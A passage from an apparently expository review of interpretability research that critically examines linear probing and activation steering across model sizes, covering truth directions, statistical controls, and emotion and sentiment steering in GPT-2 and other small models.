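| Year in which a historical figure died | 0.785 | 0.804 | 0.835 |
| Publication date of a news headline | 0.564 | 0.645 | 0.746 |

Model size makes little difference to probe results for well-known places around the world, but a much bigger difference for obscure places in New York. The Pythia models also improved with size but did much worse than Llama-2. Gurnee and Tegmark suspect this is because Pythia was trained on 300 billion tokens and Llama-2 on 2 trillion. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on even less text, so a poor probe result on GPT-2 could reflect its training data as much as its size.

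In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) gave the three Llama-2 models simple true and false statements, including comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", and plotted the activations along the directions in which they varied most. In the 7-billion-parameter model, statements grouped by surface features, such as whether they contained the word "eighty". In the 13-billion-parameter model, true and false statements separated, but "larger than" statements did so in the opposite direction from "smaller than" statements. This would happen if the direction tracked whether the first number was larger, regardless of whether the statement was true. Both kinds of statement separated in the same direction only in the 70-billion-parameter model.

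A probe trained only on "larger than" statements could therefore score very well on the 13-billion-parameter model without detecting truth. The same problem can occur between layers of one model. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) describes probes that were almost perfect on simple factual statements from layer 4 onwards. When those statements were negated, the probes at layers 4 to 10 misclassified almost all of them. The probes worked on both kinds of statement only from the middle layers onwards.

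Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, measured the effect of size more precisely on 20 base models from five families. They defined a probe's error as the chance that it ranks a random pair of examples, one from each class, the wrong way round, so guessing gives 0.5. With a million labelled examples about truth, the error fell from 0.18 in the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 to 0.056 in the 72-billion-parameter version. The results fit

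E = 0.15 × N^(−0.22)

where N is the number of parameters in billions. Each doubling in size reduces the error by about 14%. In the other families, the reduction ranged from 7 to 24%. If the Qwen2.5 formula held for the smallest GPT-2, the error would be about 0.24, much better than guessing. GPT-2 is outside the range of sizes tested, though, and had far less training text.

Probes needed many more labels to read truth from smaller models, though these results show no size at which truth suddenly becomes readable. The main type of probe that Wu and Wei tested needed about 8,200 labels to get halfway from guessing to its best performance on the smallest Qwen2.5 model, but only 240 on the largest. Someone who tests a small model with 80 prompts could easily miss a concept that the model represents.

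Wu and Wei also have a "sycophancy" dataset. In each example the assistant agrees with a user's claim, and the label marks whether the claim is false. A probe can predict these labels by detecting truth, so good performance doesn't show that the model represents a behavioural trait such as a tendency to flatter people.

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) offers one explanation of how a truth direction could develop. True statements tend to appear near other true statements, so tracking truth helps a model predict what comes next. The paper's one-layer toy model first memorised individual facts and only later separated true statements from false ones. If larger models learn the same way, they may have clearer truth directions partly because they know more facts.

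Keeping track of who has which property also seems to need a larger model. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tested whether probes could recover a pairing set up in the prompt. The probes did little or no better than chance on Pythia models with 160 and 410 million parameters, but reached accuracies of 0.65 to 0.71 in models with at least 1 billion. The probes used only a fixed middle layer in Pythia, so the smaller models might hold the information elsewhere.

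Tigges and colleagues ran into a similar limit. They gave models stories in which one character loves parties and another hates them, then had the models predict how one of the characters feels about an invitation. The 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia was the smallest model they found that could do this.

Both results matter for agreeableness because it is a trait of a particular speaker. The smallest GPT-2 can represent the sentiment of a passage without necessarily representing which character is being kind.

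### Why a high probe score is weak evidence

Suppose someone collects 40 agreeable and 40 disagreeable prompts, trains a probe on GPT-2's activations, and finds that it classifies all 80 correctly. This is almost no evidence that GPT-2 represents agreeableness, because the probe would probably do as well if the labels were random.

The smallest GPT-2 has a residual stream 768 numbers wide, so a linear probe, w·h + b, has 768 weights and a constant b to adjust. For 80 prompts, requiring an output of +1 for every agreeable prompt and −1 for every disagreeable one gives 80 equations with 769 unknowns. These have an exact solution for any assignment of labels, provided that no prompt's activation vector h lies in the flat surface that passes through the others. The same is true for any number of prompts up to 769.

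In two dimensions, a straight line can separate any three points that don't lie on one line, however they are labelled. With four points this can fail, because no straight line separates one pair of diagonally opposite corners of a square from the other pair. In 768 dimensions, the guarantee holds for up to 769 points, but chance separation remains common well beyond that. With 1,538 points, a plane can still separate them under half of all possible labellings.

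Probes can fit arbitrary labels more easily in wider models. The 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 has a residual stream 8,192 numbers wide, so a linear probe can fit any labels on up to 8,193 points in general position. Accuracy on the training prompts could therefore rise with model size even if no model represented the concept.

A difference-in-means vector is less flexible than a trained probe but has the same problem. Each prompt contributes to its own group's average, which pulls the vector towards that prompt. For 80 random points in 768 dimensions, split into two groups of 40, this puts about 99.9% of them on the correct side. The effect should be weaker for real activations, which vary mostly in fewer directions, but a clean separation of the training prompts is still not evidence of a concept.

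### Controls for probes

The first remedy is to test the probe on prompts that were not used to train it. The test set must also be large enough. With 20 held-out prompts, a probe with chance accuracy will get at least 14 right about 6% of the time. Someone who tries all 12 layers of the smallest GPT-2 and reports the best would have about a 50% chance of getting at least one such result by luck if the layers were independent. The real figure is lower because they are not independent, but it is still safer to choose the layer on one set of prompts and measure accuracy on another.

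Li and Kim trained each probe 100 times on different samples of sentences and compared the results with probes trained on shuffled labels, which show how well the same procedure does when the labels are unrelated to the sentences. They counted a probe as successful only if it was significantly better than the shuffled version and beat it by at least 5 percentage points. *What are They Thinking?* (2026) also trains probes on random vectors instead of activations, to check how well a probe can do without any information from the model.

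Testing a probe on held-out prompts and comparing it with one trained on shuffled labels will not detect a flaw in the prompts themselves. If all the agreeable prompts take place in a kitchen and all the disagreeable ones in an office, a probe that detects kitchens will score well on held-out prompts from the same set and easily beat the one trained on shuffled labels. Contrastive pairs should therefore match in place, topic and vocabulary.

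Wu and Wei made their own datasets partly because probes could predict the labels in many public datasets from the words alone. One of their pairs matched a request about printing passable banknotes with a harmless one about stage money. They also kept track of words that appeared mostly on one side of the pairs and used them on the other side in later pairs.

In many of Li and Kim's sentence pairs, the words differ before the point where one sentence becomes ungrammatical. As a check, they also placed a probe just before that point, where it should find no difference in grammaticality. It stayed within 3 percentage points of the shuffled baseline.

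A probe should also work on situations unlike those used to train it. In Marks and Tegmark's experiments, probes trained on number comparisons were over 95% accurate on statements about Spanish translations in the two larger Llama-2 models. Probes they trained to distinguish likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on some sets where false statements tended to be more probable than true ones, so the truth probes were not just detecting likely text. For agreeableness, a good test would include kind replies with negative words, which a sentiment probe would get wrong.

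Even a probe that generalises well may identify a direction with little effect on the output. Marks and Tegmark added their truth directions to false statements and measured how far the model's answers moved towards those it gave for true ones. They scored the effect on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model accepted false statements as confidently as true ones. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2, the probe weights trained on both kinds of number comparison scored only 0.07, and the difference-in-means vector from the same data scored 0.26, although both had been over 95% accurate at classifying the statements. The difference-in-means vector for likely text scored 0.70, even though it was a poor truth probe.

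### Comparing directions between models

Researchers also use cosine similarity to test whether two concepts, such as anger and fear, are closer in one model than in another. Raw values can be misleading because transformer activations are often anisotropic, meaning they lie in a narrow cone instead of spreading evenly in all directions. GPT-2's activations are strongly anisotropic.

One way to picture the cone is to write each activation as h = m + r, where m is common to all texts and r is specific to one. If the specific parts of two texts are unrelated and have the same length, the cosine similarity of the two activations is

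|m|² / (|m|² + |r|²)

This gives 0.9 if m is three times as long as r, and 0.5 if they have the same length. Two unrelated sentences could therefore have a similarity of 0.9 in one model and 0.5 in another, although neither model represents them as having anything in common.

Taking a difference in means removes the common part, and an ordinary probe can adjust for it through the constant b. Li and Kim used probes without this constant, so they subtracted the average first. They did this separately for each token, which also prevented the probes from classifying sentences by their final punctuation mark.

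Subtracting an average can distort comparisons between concepts. For example, subtracting the average of the mean activations for joy and sadness from each of them makes the two vectors exact opposites in every model. If eight emotion vectors have equal length after their average is subtracted, the average cosine similarity between pairs is −1/7, or about −0.14, whatever the model represents.

A model's width also affects how to interpret the cosine similarity between two vectors. Two random vectors typically have a similarity of about ±0.036 at a width of 768 and ±0.011 at 8,192. A similarity of 0.1 is therefore about three times the typical chance value in the smallest GPT-2 and nine times in the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2. This baseline is usually too low because real activations are anisotropic. A better baseline is the similarity between vectors recomputed in the same model and layer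 after shuffling the labels.

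## Steering experiments on GPT-2

Before GPT-2 existed, researchers could already change the sentiment of a language model's text by setting one internal value. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a recurrent network, an older design than the transformer, to predict the next byte (roughly, the next character) in 82 million Amazon reviews. One of its 4,096 units tracked sentiment so closely that a threshold on it classified film reviews with 92.3% accuracy, compared with 92.9% for a classifier using all the units. When they fixed this unit at 1, the network generated mostly positive reviews, and when they fixed it at −1, mostly negative ones. The network had roughly 80 million parameters, fewer than the smallest GPT-2, but it was trained only on product reviews, where sentiment is unusually useful for predicting what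 comes next.

In *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022) added a random vector to the activations of the smallest GPT-2 and adjusted it by gradient descent to make the model write a chosen sentence. At layers 6 and 7 of 12 this worked almost perfectly, even for long sentences and even when they added the vector only at the first position. It mostly failed at the input embedding and just before the output. Adding a vector at the middle layers can therefore control GPT-2's output precisely, but a vector optimised to produce one sentence isn't a direction for a concept.

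To steer sentiment, Subramani and colleagues found the vectors for 100 positive and 100 negative sentences from Yelp reviews, took the difference between the two averages, and added multiples of it to the vector for a new sentence. "The desserts were very bland" was unchanged at a multiple of 1 and became "very tasty" at 1.5. In the other direction, "the taste is excellent!" became repetitive text about bitter taste at 1.5 and "the taste is unpleasant" at 2. They found that high multiples often made GPT-2 repeat itself, which also happens in later experiments on the same model.

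### Love, anger and weddings in GPT-2-XL

Turner and colleagues showed that GPT-2-XL can be steered without optimisation, using a vector made from a single contrastive pair of prompts. Their "vector" is a short series of vectors, one for each token position in the steering prompts. They added these to just the first few positions of a new prompt, so the vectors affected later tokens only through the model's attention to those positions.

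The best-known example subtracts GPT-2-XL's activations for "Hate" from those for "Love" and adds the difference before layer 6 at a strength of 5. Without steering, the model continued "I hate you because" with "you are the most disgusting thing I have ever seen". With steering, it wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever".

Adding the "Anger" minus "Calm" vector before layer 20 at a strength of 10 turned continuations of "I think you're" into insults. One continuation contained the same insult four times, followed by a partial apology. Another called the reader "a disgrace", then described an invented medical study. In these examples, the vector changed the emotion of the opening words more reliably than that of the whole passage.

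A strength of 10 is very large here. At a strength of 1, the anger vector was already about as long as the residual stream it was added to, so at 10 it made up roughly 91% of the total. The text stayed coherent partly because the vector was added at only two positions, "I" and "think". Turner and colleagues found that changing the last position of a prompt reliably broke the syntax.

GPT-2 also rescales the stream to a standard length before each layer processes it. If the strength c is very large, h + c·v points almost exactly along v, and raising c further changes almost nothing after rescaling. This probably explains why one prompt still gave readable text with the anger vector at a strength of 2,000. It doesn't explain why a vector about weddings ruined the text at a strength of 100, and the experimenters had no explanation for that.

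The wedding experiments have the best measurements. Turner and colleagues made a vector from the word "weddings" minus a space, added it before layer 16 at a strength of 1, and measured perplexity, which shows how badly a model predicts a text. For a text of T tokens, it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) × the sum of log p over the tokens)

where p is the probability the model gave to each token. A perplexity of 20 means that the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Dividing the perplexity with steering by the perplexity without it gives a ratio, and a ratio below 1 means that steering made the text more probable. For comparison, they also put the word "weddings" in front of each text without adding a vector.

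| Text | Ratio with the vector | Ratio with the word in front |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences about weddings | 0.875 | 0.890 |
| Other sentences | 0.994 | 1.132 |

The vector raised the typical probability of a token in the wedding sentences by about 14% (1/0.875) and barely affected the other sentences. The extra word helped almost as much on the wedding sentences but made the others harder to predict. The steered model also did about as well as before on nearly 30,000 fill-in-the-blank general-knowledge questions. These tests are better evidence than a few striking continuations because they cover a lot of text and can show whether steering damaged the model.

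The best layer for adding the vector depended on the measure. When GPT-2-XL continued "I went up to my friend and said", the vector had its largest effect at layer 6, where over 90% of continuations mentioned weddings, compared with about 2% without steering. But adding it before about layer 9 also made sentences about the shipping industry less probable. This side effect was weaker at layers 10 to 17.

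Weddings may also be an easy topic to steer towards. With vectors for a range of other topics and a more neutral prompt, the share of continuations that GPT-3.5 judged to be on topic rose by only 5 to 20%, and the vector for art didn't work.

The team ran a similar test of sentiment with the word "worst" and reviews of a Las Vegas buffet. The vector made negative reviews more probable, with a ratio of about 0.96 in the middle layers. It also made neutral and positive reviews more probable, but by less, so it seems to have encoded both a negative opinion and the general style of a restaurant review.

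### How far the controls go

As a control, Turner and colleagues added random vectors with the same length as the anger vector. They saw no obvious change at the length matching a strength of 1. At the length matching a strength of 10, the text changed noticeably but stayed about as coherent as before; in one case, GPT-2-XL started calling Shrek "she".

They then compared the model's next-token probabilities with and without each vector, over dozens of prompts. The anger vector changed the probabilities less than the random one did. They read this as a sign that the anger vector has a more targeted effect. That is a reasonable reading, but the test measured the size of the change, not how angry the text became. A stricter control would score the text generated with each vector for anger. It would also test vectors made from the difference in activations between unrelated prompts, because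 GPT-2's activations vary mostly in a limited set of directions that a random vector mostly misses.

The steering vector might only have the effect of adding an extra word to the prompt. To test this, the researchers took the difference between "Anger" and "Calm" at the input embedding, before any layer had processed the words, and added it at layer 20. The continuations were hardly angrier than usual. This could be partly because residual stream vectors are much shorter early in the network. But a difference taken before layer 2 and scaled up by a factor of about 2.9, to match the length of the normal steering vector, still worked less well than the normal one. The layers in between evidently add something useful, at least for anger.

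### Failures and selected examples

Small changes to the steering prompts could make a vector ineffective. An anger vector made from " anger", in lower case with a leading space, minus "calm" had little effect at a strength of 10, even though its length was comparable to the original's. GPT-2 splits the two versions into different tokens. A researcher who had tried only the lower-case version might have concluded that GPT-2-XL has no anger direction.

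Adding "Love" without subtracting "Hate" also failed in the published example, where GPT-2-XL produced a hostile rant. Not everyone agrees that the subtraction matters. In a blind comparison, one reader found "Love" alone more loving 15 times and "Love" minus "Hate" more loving 12 times.

Turner's team spent about an hour trying to make GPT-2-XL write in French, without success. They subtracted the activations for "My name is" from those for "Je m'appelle", and the resulting vector led the model to explain that "appelle" is a mare. Another researcher then tried the smallest GPT-2 with dozens of activation differences based on sentences that switch from English to French partway through. The model switched to text that looked like French but was nonsense. It also wrote nonsense when given a French prompt without steering. The first failure therefore came from a poor choice of prompts, and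 the remaining problem was the small model's inability to write French.

Steering failed more completely with a conditional rule. Turner and colleagues tried to make GPT-2-XL write a long scream after every mention of "goose", using a vector derived from a sentence that stated the rule. Given a prompt about geese in New York parks, the model produced broken sentences about dying. A fixed vector pushes in the same direction whether or not the word "goose" has appeared, so the model would still have to detect when the rule applied. It may have been unable to follow the rule even as an ordinary instruction.

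The reported successes also reflect some selection. Turner and colleagues tried various pairs, layers and strengths until they found ones that worked, then generated three continuations for each and printed the most convincing one. They dropped one of 12 demonstrations because its continuations were unimpressive. The "so beautiful" continuation was the best of 30, chosen partly to avoid swearing.

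If a vector does nothing but one in five continuations looks like a success by chance, the best of three will look like a success 49% of the time (1 − 0.8³), and the best of 30 almost always will. One in five is surely too high for "I hate you because", which GPT-2 rarely continues with a declaration of love, so that example is still some evidence that the vector works. The team also repeated the demonstrations with other random seeds, and again with sampling settings that an outside researcher had chosen without knowing theirs, and judged that the effects held up.

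These experiments used a frequency penalty, which lowers a token's score for each time it has already appeared and so makes loops less likely. Steering GPT-2 without this penalty could produce much more repetition, even with an equally good vector.

### Topic, sentiment or behaviour

Most of the vectors that worked on GPT-2-XL changed the text's topic or sentiment. The table groups the main examples by their effect on the continuations, which doesn't always match the steering prompts.

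| Steering prompts | Effect on the continuation | Best description |
|---|---|---|
| "weddings" minus a space | More wedding words | Topic |
| "Love" minus "Hate" | Affection replaces disgust | Sentiment |
| "Anger" minus "Calm" | Insults | Emotion |
| "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" minus the same sentence with France | Visitors flock to the Vatican | Fact or topic |
| "Intent to praise" minus "Intent to hurt" | "I want to kill you because you're such a" leads to "great actor" | Sentiment, perhaps behaviour |
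| "I NEVER talk about people getting hurt" minus "I talk about people getting hurt" | An injury goes undescribed, in odd wording | Attempted behaviour |

The last vector comes closest to a general way of acting, since a writer could avoid a subject in any story. The prompt described a rock flying towards a child and ended "so sadly the rock". Without steering, GPT-2-XL wrote that the rock hit the child in the head. With steering, it wrote that the rock "was never talked about", and the story turned to a secret that the narrator had kept from almost everyone. The model had put the vector's words into the story rather than telling it in a way that left out the injury.

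A longer wedding vector had a similar effect. Its prompts were "I talk about weddings constantly" and the opposite, and a character in the steered text said, "I'm going to talk about weddings a lot in this book". Copying like this can look like a change in behaviour if the only test is whether the right words appear.

The praise vector is the closest thing to agreeableness, and its effect may well be real. But the evidence is a few continuations of a violent prompt, where replacing an insult with a compliment counts as success. To qualify as a behavioural direction in the sense used here, the vector would need to make a character help a stranger or back down in an argument.

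Turner and colleagues also tried several of the same vectors on a larger model, the 13-billion-parameter version of the first Llama. The vectors for love and praise worked, but those for anger, the Eiffel Tower and avoiding injuries did not. The researchers used the same layers and strengths as for GPT-2-XL, which may explain the failures.

### A fear direction in the smallest GPT-2

In April 2026, a hobbyist tried to reproduce Anthropic's work on emotions in Claude using the 124-million-parameter GPT-2. He wrote 40 pairs of descriptions of frightening and calm situations without emotion words, such as standing at the edge of a rooftop and at the edge of a meadow. He used the difference in means between the frightening and calm sets as the fear direction and tested it on ten held-out pairs.

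The direction separated the held-out fear and calm prompts at all 12 layers, and the post reports no overlap between the two groups at any layer. Cohen's d, the gap between the two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within each group, ranged from 1.50 to 1.86.

Those two results don't fit together well. If the readings in each group follow a normal distribution with the same spread, the overlap between the groups is

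overlap = 2 × Φ(−d/2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. For d = 1.86 this gives 35%, and even the best dividing line would put about 18% of prompts on the wrong side, or three or four out of 20.

Outliers could explain the difference. Suppose nine fear prompts have a reading of 1 and one has a reading of 6, while nine calm prompts have −1 and one has −6. The groups don't overlap, but the two extreme readings increase the spread so much that d is only 1.9. Something like this may have happened, and a plot of the 20 readings at each layer would show whether it did.

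The direction may also represent something broader than fear. The hobbyist points out that rooftops and midnight car parks share other features, such as danger and unfamiliarity, and that the vector could represent any of these. Testing on held-out pairs written in the same style can't rule this out.

Steering was less successful. He added the vector at layer 7, where the groups were furthest apart, at strengths from −20 to 40. The only prompt was a moral question about whether to tell a roommate that you have read their private messages. At strength 5, GPT-2 stayed roughly on topic but invented a story of romantic betrayal. It repeated "I was so confused" at 10 and "I was so angry" at 15. Negative strengths immediately made the text incoherent.

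He concluded that GPT-2 has the fear direction but is too fragile to stay coherent when steered with it. The evidence is thin, as he acknowledged. He used only one prompt and no random vectors for comparison, so the betrayal story could be an effect of the vector or GPT-2 drifting off topic, as it often does. The loops are also hard to interpret, because GPT-2 repeats itself without steering too.

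### Emotion steering in nine small models

*Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, which Jihoon Jeong also published in April 2026, reached a much more positive conclusion about the same GPT-2. It covers steering in nine models with up to 3 billion parameters. For base models such as GPT-2, Jeong made each emotion vector from just three short passages by recording the middle-layer activations at the last token and subtracting the average for neutral passages.

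Jeong then scaled each vector to a length of 1, written u here, and added it at every layer:

h′ = h + s × |h| × u

The strength s is a fraction of the residual stream's length, so s = 0.02 adds a push 2% as long as the stream at each layer. GPT-2 has 12 layers, so the pushes add up to at most about a quarter of the stream's length.

The clearest GPT-2 result comes from steering an aggressive prompt towards calm. When the steering strength rose from 0.01 to 0.02, a separate emotion classifier's anger score for the continuation fell from 0.945 to 0.041, and its joy score rose from 0.001 to 0.527. Fluency declined but did not collapse as steering grew stronger. Perplexity under another language model, a rough measure of fluency where higher means less fluent, rose from 29.8 at a strength of 0.005 to 52.1 at 0.05.

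The drop in anger may be less sudden than it looks, because Jeong used greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. Each steering strength therefore gives only one text, and the drop is measured by comparing two texts. Greedy decoding also exaggerates small changes. If one word has a probability of 51% and another 49%, a slight change in steering strength can make the second word more probable, and everything after it may be different. Sampling twenty continuations at each strength would show whether anger really falls so suddenly.

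It is also odd that a vector for calm produced joy. The vector may be shifting the text from negative to positive sentiment in general, which we would expect from the GPT-2 probing results, or the three calm passages may have been happy.

Across the models, the classifier measured a shift in the expected direction in 37 of 40 comparisons. If the vectors had no effect and either direction were equally likely, the expected number would be 20. But the comparisons may not all be independent, because some involve a base model and its tuned version, which may behave alike. There is also no control with random vectors, which matters most when the unsteered text is already extreme, because almost any disturbance will make a furious text less furious. Finally, there should be 45 comparisons rather than 40, since there are nine models with five emotion scenarios each.

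Jeong offers another measure as evidence, the change in how far the activations lie along the emotion vector. This rose in every model, by 56 to 88 points for the four emotions added to GPT-2. It would have risen anyway. Because u has a length of 1, the reading immediately after the push is

u·h′ = u·h + s × |h|

so it goes up by s × |h| even if the rest of the model ignores the vector. Later layers could cancel the push, and the result shows that they didn't, but that is far from showing a change in behaviour. The formula also suggests a simple reason for the enormous changes in Gemma 3, up to 7,591 points. A model with a longer residual stream gets a proportionally longer push.

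### Fluent, repetitive and incoherent text

Jeong sorts the steered models into three regimes by what happens to their text at high steering strengths. "Surgical" models stay coherent, "repetitive" ones repeat words, and "explosive" ones produce text to which another model assigns extremely low probability.

| Model | Perplexity at strength 0.005 | Perplexity at strength 0.05 | Regime |
|---|---|---|---|
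| GPT-2 124M | 29.8 | 52.1 | Surgical |
| Gemma 2 2B, base | 29.8 | 5.0 | Surgical |
| Gemma 2 2B, instruction-tuned | 47.5 | 41.4 | Surgical |
| Gemma 3 1B, base | 39.8 | 25.1 | Repetitive |
| Gemma 3 1B, instruction-tuned | 60.5 | 19.6 | Repetitive |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, base | 78.8 | 958.8 | Explosive |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, instruction-tuned | 40.8 | 958.8 | Explosive |
| Llama 3.2 3B, base | 14.9 | 1,869.8 | Explosive |
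| Llama 3.2 3B, instruction-tuned | 28.7 | 1,252.9 | Explosive |

GPT-2, the smallest model here, withstood steering far better than Llama 3.2, the largest. This counts against the hobbyist's suggestion that small models are too fragile to steer. It doesn't show that GPT-2 is easier to steer, because a strength of 0.05 may be well above the useful range for Llama.

The perplexity figures don't support the three labels very well. Jeong explains Gemma 3's low perplexity by pointing out that repetitive text is easy to predict, so the score can look good while the text gets worse. But the largest proportional fall in the table, from 29.8 to 5.0, is in the base version of Gemma 2, which is labelled surgical. Its text may have been coherent, but the only way to know is to read it, and then the label depends on that reading rather than on perplexity.

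### Missing separation results for GPT-2

The paper also measures how distinct the emotions are inside each model, using the average cosine similarity between pairs of emotion vectors. A lower value means they are more distinct. The average ranged from 0.60 to 0.67 for vectors from passages the model read, and from 0.36 to 0.63 for vectors from stories it wrote. The vectors from the model's own stories were more distinct in all seven comparisons. Similarity did not fall consistently as model size increased.

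This table omits GPT-2, as does the one that compares the emotion vectors with a baseline for anisotropy. The paper therefore reports steering results for GPT-2 but no evidence that the model's 20 emotion vectors differ much from one another. The vectors for "calm" and "loving" could be nearly the same and both still lower a text's anger score.

The similarities for the other models are hard to interpret too. Every emotion vector has the same neutral average subtracted from it, which alone makes the vectors similar. Suppose the activations for joy, sadness and neutral text were orthogonal, each with a length of 1. Then joy minus neutral and sadness minus neutral would have a dot product of 1 and a squared length of 2 each, giving a cosine similarity of 0.5. Jeong found no negative similarity between opposite emotions in any model and takes this as a possible sign that small models don't organise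 emotions from positive to negative, but the subtraction could be enough to explain it.

Jeong reports a Cohen's d of −107.5 for the advantage of self-written stories, a figure that needs particular caution. It is over 50 times the size of the values in the fear test. It comes from recalculating the average similarity in one model, leaving out a single story or passage each time. The recalculated averages share most of their data and so hardly vary, which makes d very large whether or not the difference matters in practice.

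### Why the two tests of the smallest GPT-2 disagree

The hobbyist got one interpretable output from the 124-million-parameter GPT-2, while Jeong shifted text from anger to joy and kept it fairly fluent. Their methods differ enough to explain much of the disagreement, though they also tested different emotions.

The hobbyist added a steering vector only at layer 7. Jeong made small additions at all 12 layers, which probably keeps each layer's input closer to the inputs it was trained on. Their strengths aren't directly comparable, because Jeong's 0.02 is a fraction of the residual stream's norm, while the hobbyist's 5 isn't scaled to the stream. The lowest positive strength the hobbyist describes is 5, and by 10 the text was repeating itself. If the useful range for his vector is mostly below 5, his sweep missed most of it.

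The prompts also matter. Jeong's aggressive prompt started near the top of the anger scale, so the score had plenty of room to fall. The roommate question had no obvious emotional starting point, and it asked for moral advice, which GPT-2, as a base model, gives badly. Fear could have changed that advice in many ways, and it isn't clear which would have counted as success.

The hobbyist also judged the text by reading it and looking for a coherent response, while Jeong used a classifier and perplexity. A classifier would probably give "I was so angry. I was so angry." a high score for anger, and the repetition would keep its perplexity low, so by Jeong's measures it might have passed for successful steering towards anger.

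A small experiment could settle this by running both vectors on the same 50 prompts, at one layer and at all layers, with random vectors for comparison and strengths stated as fractions of the residual stream's norm. It would take little compute, since the smallest GPT-2 runs on a laptop. For now, Jeong's result is decent evidence that an emotion vector can change the emotional tone of GPT-2's text, and the fear test shows how easily the same model falls into loops.

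### No known test of a personality trait

There appears to be no published experiment that steers agreeableness, or any other personality trait, in GPT-2 by adding vectors to its activations, though researchers may have changed its apparent personality through prompts or further training.

Trait experiments tend to use larger and newer models than GPT-2. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026), for example, tests agreeableness in six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. It uses lettered yes-or-no questions, and GPT-2 would struggle with that format even if it had an agreeableness direction.

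The love and praise vectors are the closest substitutes for an agreeableness vector, and results with them suggest that one could at least make GPT-2-XL sound warmer. Banayeeanzade and colleagues suspected that their agreeableness vectors did little more than make the text sound warmer, even in much larger models. Nobody seems to have checked whether this is also true of GPT-2.

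## Steering the same concept at several model sizes

Researchers have applied one steering method to several sizes of the same model to separate the effect of size from differences in training. They have tested simple concepts, refusal and the language a model works in, and found opposite trends. More concepts should be steerable with a vector in larger Pythia models, but a refusal vector has less effect on larger Llama 2 Chat models.

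### Reading the answer before the last layer

Billa's Pythia results depend on the logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. The logit lens applies the model's final scoring step to the residual stream at an earlier layer, which gives the token the model would favour if it skipped the remaining layers.

Billa used prompts with a one-token answer, such as "Paris is the capital of". He defined linear accuracy at layer ℓ as

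A_lin(ℓ) = (prompts whose top-scoring token at layer ℓ is correct) / (all prompts)

This needs no training, and because Gemma-2-2B has about 256,000 tokens to choose from, a lucky guess is very unlikely.

A low A_lin could mean that the model hasn't computed the answer yet, or that it represents the answer in a form that the output step can't decode. To separate these cases, Billa trained a small nonlinear network to adjust the residual stream before the output step, then measured the accuracy again. He called the new accuracy A_mlp, and the difference A_mlp − A_lin the probe gap. These are his results for simple sums in Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, numbered from 0.

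| Layer | A_lin | A_mlp | Probe gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 0.000 | 0.880 | 0.880 |
| 21 | 0.264 | 0.874 | 0.611 |
| 22 | 0.545 | 0.904 | 0.359 |
| 23 | 0.686 | 0.886 | 0.200 |

Billa distinguishes three regimes. Where A_mlp is low, the residual stream doesn't yet represent the concept, and he concludes that no steering method can work. Where A_mlp is high but A_lin is low, the stream represents the concept, but the representation isn't aligned with the output tokens. A difference-in-means vector then has no effect, though a nonlinear method might work. Where A_lin is high, a difference-in-means vector should work.

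The distinction between "not represented" and "represented but not aligned" is less firm than it looks. At its best layer, the nonlinear network answered every geography prompt correctly, while Gemma answered only 60% correctly. The network must have learned some geography from the prompts Billa trained it on. A high A_mlp may therefore show only that the residual stream identifies the question, not that the model has computed the answer.

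Billa also trained ordinary linear probes on Gemma-2-2B. They were over 93% accurate at every layer, yet steering at the early layers had no effect. On sequences such as "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday", steering at the layer where the probe was most accurate raised the probability of the target answer by 0.004, compared with 0.350 at the best layer for steering.

The accuracy of his probes may be better explained by the unequal sizes of the groups they had to separate. Only 10 of the 433 sequence prompts had the target answer, "November". If the probe had to separate those 10 from the rest, as his description suggests, it could score 98% by always choosing the larger group. Doing the same would score 90% on geography and 88% on arithmetic. He attributes the accuracy to the width of the residual stream, since a probe with 2,304 weights can separate almost any two groups, but he measured it on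 held-out prompts, where spare weights don't help. The probes may have learned very little, so their 93% accuracy is weaker evidence than it appears that a concept can be readable without being steerable.

### Pythia from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters

For the size comparison, Billa wrote sets of prompts with two possible one-token answers each, such as "Europe" or "Asia", "metal" or "wood", and "positive" or "negative". Each answer had about 22 prompts, written in the same few templates. The uniform format matters because his earlier tasks differed in format and number of answers, and across them A_lin barely predicted which tasks could be steered. He computed the difference in mean activations between prompts with the two answers, added it to the activations for prompts with the non-target answer, and measured how much the probability of the target answer rose. Only 23 of the 25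 sets could be used with Pythia, because it splits an answer in each of the other two into several tokens.

| | 160M | 410M | 1B | 2.8B | 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average peak A_lin | 0.055 | 0.075 | 0.087 | 0.111 | 0.118 |
| "Steerable" concepts, of 23 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| Average rise in target probability | 0.011 | 0.038 | 0.022 | 0.030 | 0.037 |
| Correlation of A_lin with that rise | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

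Billa reports that the number of steerable concepts rises from 5 to 9 with model size, levelling off from 2.8 billion parameters, and that the average effect grows about 3.4-fold. However, Billa counts a concept as steerable if A_lin exceeds 0.1 at some layer, which predicts steering but does not measure it. The prediction is least accurate in the smallest model, which is also the closest in size to the smallest GPT-2.

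The measured effect jumps between 160 and 410 million parameters, drops at 1 billion, and then climbs back to its 410-million level. With so few concepts, this could be noise. A single concept whose target probability rose by an extra 0.37 would account for the whole difference between the 410-million and 1-billion-parameter models. The smallest Pythia probably steers worse than the others, but the other four are hard to rank.

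Concepts that steer well in one model tend to steer well in others. A_lin in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model had a correlation of 0.85 with the steering effect in the 8-billion-parameter Llama. A small model can therefore be useful for screening concepts of this kind.

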